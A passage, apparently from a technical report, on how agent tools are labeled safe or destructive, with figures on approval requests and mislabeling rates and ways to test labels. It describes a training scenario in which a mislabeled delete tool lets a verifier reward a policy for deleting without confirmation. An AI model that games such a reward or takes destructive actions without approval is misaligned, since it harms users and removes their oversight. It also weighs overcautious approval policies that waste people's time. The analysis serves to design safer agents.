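More detailed classes didn't reduce interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted how often different policies would ask for approval. Asking before every write would have meant 1,895 requests. Their system would have made 1,904, or about 1.6 per run, partly because it also checks for outgoing private data.

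### When a label is wrong

Overly cautious labels waste people's time. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of having every application ask for approval before using any tool not labeled safe. For the 25 finished applications in their sample, the share of destructive tool-and-application pairs that run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But the share of harmless pairs that require approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, counting only tools that a first automatic search had flagged as risky.

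Labels that are too lenient cause the remaining 5.4%. They mark destructive tools as read-only or as making only harmless changes. Including tools that the automatic search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and kits. Some of these labels may be correct under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive", but the harm to a user whose agent emails the wrong person is the same.

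Wrong labels do more damage in training than in a single application. Suppose someone marks the calendar's delete tool as read-only. The verifier then accepts unconfirmed deletions in every run. If the reward also includes a small penalty for length, a run that deletes without asking scores higher than one that asks. Training would then teach the policy to skip confirmation, and the policy might do the same with other tools.

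A developer can catch some of these errors by calling each tool on a copy of the application and comparing the stored data before and after. This would expose a delete tool marked as read-only. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that applications disable a tool that departs from its declared behaviour, or switch to a safer one. Neither method is reliable for effects outside the stored data, such as an email sent to a meeting's guests.
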